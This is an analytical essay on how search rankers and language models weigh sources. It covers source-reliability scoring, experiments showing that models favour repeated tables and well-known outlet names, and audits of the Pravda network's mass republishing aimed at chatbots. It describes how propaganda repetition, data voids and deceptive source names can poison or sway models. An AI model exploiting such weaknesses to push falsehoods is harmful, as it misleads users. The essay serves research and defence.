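Independent publishers have the opposite complaint, that search engines favour big names. PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers spam revenue while small sites burned* describes a meeting at which Google staff reportedly acknowledged that a ranking change had unintentionally ruined good small sites, and argues that the Commission was meanwhile protecting large publishers that profit from their domains' reputations. Google says that many smaller creators support its policy because it stops others from outranking them by using another site's reputation. PPC Land's article is openly partisan and Google's claim is self-interested, so neither is good evidence of how often small sites lose out.

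Source scores can entrench established sites, because a highly rated source appears more often and so has more chances to earn credit. In Lu and colleagues' first test, all six sources started with equal scores, but the cleanest source's share of use grew from about 40 per cent in the first hundred queries to more than 80 per cent later. This was the right outcome because that source remained the best throughout, but it would have been wrong if early luck had decided which source came out ahead or if the leading source had later got worse.

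Their scoring rule makes both problems more likely because it adds up credit instead of calculating a rate. Every source starts with 10 points. Suppose a source gains 0.3 points each time one of its pages contributes to a correct answer and loses 0.3 each time one contributes to a wrong answer. An established source that contributes to 100 answers, 80 of them correct, gains 24 points and loses 6, which leaves it with 28. A new source that contributes to five answers, all correct, has 11.5. The established source would then have to contribute to 55 wrong answers in a row before its total fell to the new source's.

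Partial pooling would treat the newcomer better. If similar sources are right 80 per cent of the time on average, and the designer gives that average the weight of 20 checked answers, the established source's estimate is 96/120, or 80 per cent. The newcomer's is 21/25, or 84 per cent.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon adjusted their source weights after each query, using the correct labels as feedback. The weight for government pages rose from 0.90 to 0.995, and the weight for peer-reviewed papers rose from 0.95 to 1. Blogs and unknown sources never reached the top five results, so their weights didn't change. The researchers consider it correct to infer nothing about unobserved sources. But these sources went unobserved partly because their initial weights were low. An unknown source's page has to be 2.7 times as similar to the query as a peer-reviewed paper to outrank it.

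Unknown sources also have a lower weight (0.35) than user posts (0.40). A careful new website would therefore rank below an anonymous comment that matched the query equally well, just because nobody had classified the website.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest practical reasons to keep consulting lower-rated sources. When the program consulted only one source per query, the smaller model was less accurate than it was without any scores. With five of the six sources, accuracy came close to the level for clean data. Consulting all six lowered accuracy again, so leaving out the least useful source helped.

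A search service could reserve some places for little-known sites, but spammers would exploit this by registering many domains, each of which would get a trial. A safer method is to check a sample of each new site's pages in the background, before many users see them. Eldifrawi and colleagues found that scoring documents makes this possible once a site has published a reasonable number of articles.

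### Correct minority views

Suppose four well-rated newspapers repeat the company's statement that the street fair caused the outbreak. A local doctor reports on a new blog that a laboratory has matched the bacterium in the Mill Lane tank to the one in the patients. RA-RAG would query the newspapers first, get four relevant answers and stop before it reached the blog. If it included the doctor, and estimated the doctor's reliability at 0.5 and each newspaper's at 0.85, the newspapers' answer would win the vote by 13 to 1.5.

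Defenders of source weighting can reply that most pages like the doctor's are wrong. If 1,000 pages from poorly rated sites contradict well-rated sites and only 50 of those pages are right, promoting them all would show users 19 false pages for each true one. That is a good reason to rank such pages low by default, but a weaker reason to remove them from the index, because then nobody could find the 50 correct ones through search.

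Source weights can also protect a minority, as when one reliable source outvoted two unreliable ones about the date of the returning television series. Among dissenters who are right, weighting therefore helps those who already have good records and hurts those who don't, such as the doctor with a new blog.

Scoring claims could help the doctor, since the laboratory's result supports the claim no matter who publishes it. But a claim checker has to search for its evidence. If its search program uses the same source weights, it may miss the blog too and find only four newspapers that all agree. For disputed claims, a designer could run a second search without source weights, looking for original records such as laboratory reports. The system could also show the answer that lost the vote, with its evidence, alongside the winning one.

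The program could also reasonably reduce the effect of the source weight when a page links to evidence that others can check. The doctor's post could then rank well because it linked to the laboratory report. If the doctor only said that a match existed, the program would have to rely on the blog's record, which is very short because the blog is a week old.

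## How language models weigh sources against content and repetition

Even if the search program fetches the doctor's blog post along with the four newspapers, the language model that writes the answer still has to choose between them. It weighs them in ways it learned in training, regardless of the scores the search program used. Putting the most reliable page first achieves little if the model follows whichever answer appears most often.

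In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested models on 238 contested questions, using about 2,200 paragraphs from web pages that disagreed about the answers. The models' answers mostly matched the paragraph that was more relevant to the question. Features that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect. The study didn't test whether the name attached to a text matters. Two studies from early 2026 kept the text the same and changed the name, and the models' answers changed.

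### Invented sources and repeated tables

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers gave each model pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events, which it could not have read about in training. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which was right. Both answers were equally plausible. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the model's "preference", meaning only how far the probability of each answer moved.

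All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

This ranking is a reasonable default, but it doesn't account for who knows about the subject, and neither do the reranking weights for journals and blogs. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

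Repetition reversed the ranking. The researchers set one government agency against social media users in three ways:

| How the social media answer appeared | Average change in preference | Answer the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

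Under the copying calculation, a second independent user adds evidence and a second copy of the table adds none. The models responded in nearly the opposite way. Adding a second user moved them by only 6 points when the table appeared once, while adding a second copy moved them by 30 points even without a second user.

An instruction to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with training. They made a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and adjusted the copy to minimise

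$$L=0.2\,D(t\,\|\,s_1)+0.8\,D(t\,\|\,s_2)$$

Here $t$ is the original model's answer probabilities when each table appears once, $s_1$ is the copy's probabilities for the same prompt, and $s_2$ is the copy's probabilities when one table appears twice. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the copy close to the original model's source preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table is repeated.

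The training data used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the tests used government agencies and social media users. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 and raised the preference for the government from 3.4 points to 9.1. Before training, repetition had almost ten times as much effect as the difference between a government agency and a social media user. In a second comparison, between a government table and one with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79 per cent, and the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government.

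The method makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, because it preserves whatever ranking the model started with. Schuster and colleagues also didn't test it on ordinary web pages, where copies often differ in wording. The copies in their experiment were identical tables, so a program could have solved the problem by deleting the duplicates.

### Preferences for real outlets

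*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on real names. In one task, a model read two news stories with the same meaning, attributed to different outlets, and chose which one had higher journalistic standards. Larger models generally had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed with each other.

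Some preferences depended sensibly on the subject. The models chose the paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when comparing medical papers, but 19 per cent of the time when comparing papers on computer vision. The subject made less difference for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

The researchers then used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles side by side. The models chose one of three articles about each event. Most favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and the preference was stronger when the models could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names, the models often chose by name instead of by article. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

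Giving weight to an outlet's name isn't always a mistake, since its record is evidence, and the experiment didn't measure which outlets were more accurate. But a model that still relies on the name after reading the article may miss evidence in the article itself. GPT-4.1 Nano's preference also depended partly on how the name was written. It chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time under its full name but only 53 per cent under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this with a deceptive name.

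Instructions worked better when they told a model which information to use. When choosing between Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48 per cent of the time without guidance and 70 per cent of the time when the prompt asked it to prioritise price. For news, this suggests asking a model to compare specific evidence, such as who saw the laboratory result, instead of asking it to be unbiased.

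### How a model could learn whom to trust

Developers usually train language models on documents without a record of where each one came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in models, argues that models can therefore learn to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

A model can learn more from a statement if it carries a label that marked reliable statements earlier in training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on statements that linked made-up names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with the first string always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the second never did. The researchers then trained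 the model on new statements, with no questions to confirm or contradict them. The model learned more from those that began with the first string.

In a variation, the first string marked true statements for 95 per cent of names, and the second marked false statements for 95 per cent. The model then absorbed the first string's false statements more than the second string's true ones, even though the questions and answers contradicted those false statements. A model that learned from newspapers this way might have absorbed Jayson Blair's fabrications because his newspaper was usually accurate.

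The effects were small, and the data were artificial. On one test the model also learned more from statements with an unfamiliar string than from those with the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain. But *Taken out of context* (2023) found a similar preference for reliable sources when the sources were named news outlets. After training on two sources that described the same chatbots differently, models gave the answers of the one that other training examples had more often supported.

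Source labels can also help with ordinary web text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text, and models learned faster. Tests that replaced the addresses with meaningless codes showed that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) matched one trained without addresses on 100 billion. Scores for each document's educational quality and labels for its topic and format did not help consistently. These results support grouping text by source, but they measure how efficiently a model learns, not whether it believes true claims.

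Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge when its training data contained seven parts junk to one part useful text. Adding a fixed string to the useful documents helped the model answer questions about them. Whether a document counted as useful depended on how often documents covered its subject, so this result also does not show that a model can learn to recognise the truth.

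Nobody has shown that preferences for real outlets arise in these ways. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards", but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News, for example, had a high count but a low rank. Two models with the same base but different later training also had markedly different preferences, so the original web text can't be the only cause.

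Repetition in that text can still affect a model's answers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links state control of the media to models' answers about governments. Commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. In some languages, state media make up much of the available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts their share of Uyghur web data at 17.8 per cent.

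### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the newspaper, repeats claims on a far larger scale than any experiment. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network had about 150 domains and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites publish in dozens of languages, reposting material from Russian state media, officials and influencers instead of writing their own stories. One English-language site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, which suggests the network was targeting search engines and chatbots instead of human readers.

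NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. A month after that report, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a similar test and got a very different result:

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 | 13, eight times each |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 34% | 5% |
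| Linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts and the scoring. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to produce misinformation, and another third were worded as if the false claim were true. NewsGuard also counted a response that repeated the claim as misinformation even if it included a warning. When NewsGuard asked why the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no links to the Pravda network in the responses.

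NewsGuard attributes its result to the large number of articles the network publishes. Alyukov and colleagues instead blame data voids, subjects on which reliable coverage is scarce. All 34 of their responses that linked to the network came from narrow prompts, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Only four of the 34 used the links to support a falsehood.

Their evidence is good on what chatbots cite, though three prompts are too few to establish how chatbots handle widely debunked claims in general. Their evidence on training is weaker, because links show what the search step found, and an absence of links doesn't rule out an effect on the model's training. They also argue that the network doesn't seem to target voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. That argument is about the network's intentions, but an article can fill a void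 whether or not its publisher meant it to.

The two explanations are compatible, because copies should have the most influence where little contradicts them. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blamed such gaps. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a working paper in which Morgan Wack and colleagues found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

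In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about newer Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The test had no prompts designed to produce misinformation, so it can't measure how much chatbots had improved since the earlier audit.

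### Publisher labels, claim evidence or both

A publisher label can stop a model from using a known Pravda site, but the network keeps adding domains. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the sites in March 2025 and then cited the network's posts on the Russian platform VK. The material can also reach better-rated sites such as Wikipedia, which cited it, according to CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network*.

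Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested how well a list of propaganda domains identifies pages that support pro-Kremlin narratives. Human readers judged whether each of 2,183 search results in nine languages supported a particular narrative, and 388 did. The list found only 35 per cent of these. Of the pages it missed, 69 per cent were on mainstream news, government, international-organisation or fact-checking sites. GPT-5.4, which read the pages, found 69 per cent of the supporting ones. Of the pages it flagged, 73 per cent supported the narrative, compared with 43 per cent for the list. The human readers agreed only moderately, and because they judged support for narratives, the results don't show how many pages contained false claims.

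A designer could give the model a reliability score for each publisher instead of removing pages, but models differ in how much such scores affect their answers. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source suggested wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. When the prompt described the source as 90 per cent reliable instead of 20 per cent, the rate at which Gemma followed it rose from 1.3 to 58.6 per cent. Claude's rate rose from 2.6 to 20.3 per cent, and GPT-5.4's changed little.

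Some models also follow sources they should not. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25 per cent of the time does no better than guessing, and any answer from a source that is never right can be ruled out. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that versions of Gemma and Qwen moved towards the source's answer in both cases. Having a program calculate the effect of a reliability score is safer than leaving the arithmetic to the model.

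Evidence about the claim itself can help wherever the claim appears. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) tested a system that used the company's publisher ratings to exclude unreliable sites, and gave the model a written debunking whenever a question or answer matched a known false claim. Leading chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods on 20 per cent of the prompts, and NewsGuard's system repeated none. However, NewsGuard sells both sets of data and didn't report testing them separately. The test also used only 30 prompts, and a system that failed on one prompt in 20 would get through 30 without a failure about a fifth of the time.

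Publisher ratings miss new domains and debunkings miss new claims, so a system should use both. It should also merge copies of a text before passing them to the model. Schuster and colleagues' results support showing a repeated text once, with the names of everyone who published it. Because the models gave little weight to a second source in that format, the program should also label the sources that have evidence of their own. For Mill Lane, the model would then receive the doctor's laboratory report and one copy of the company's statement, with a note that four newspapers had repeated the statement.
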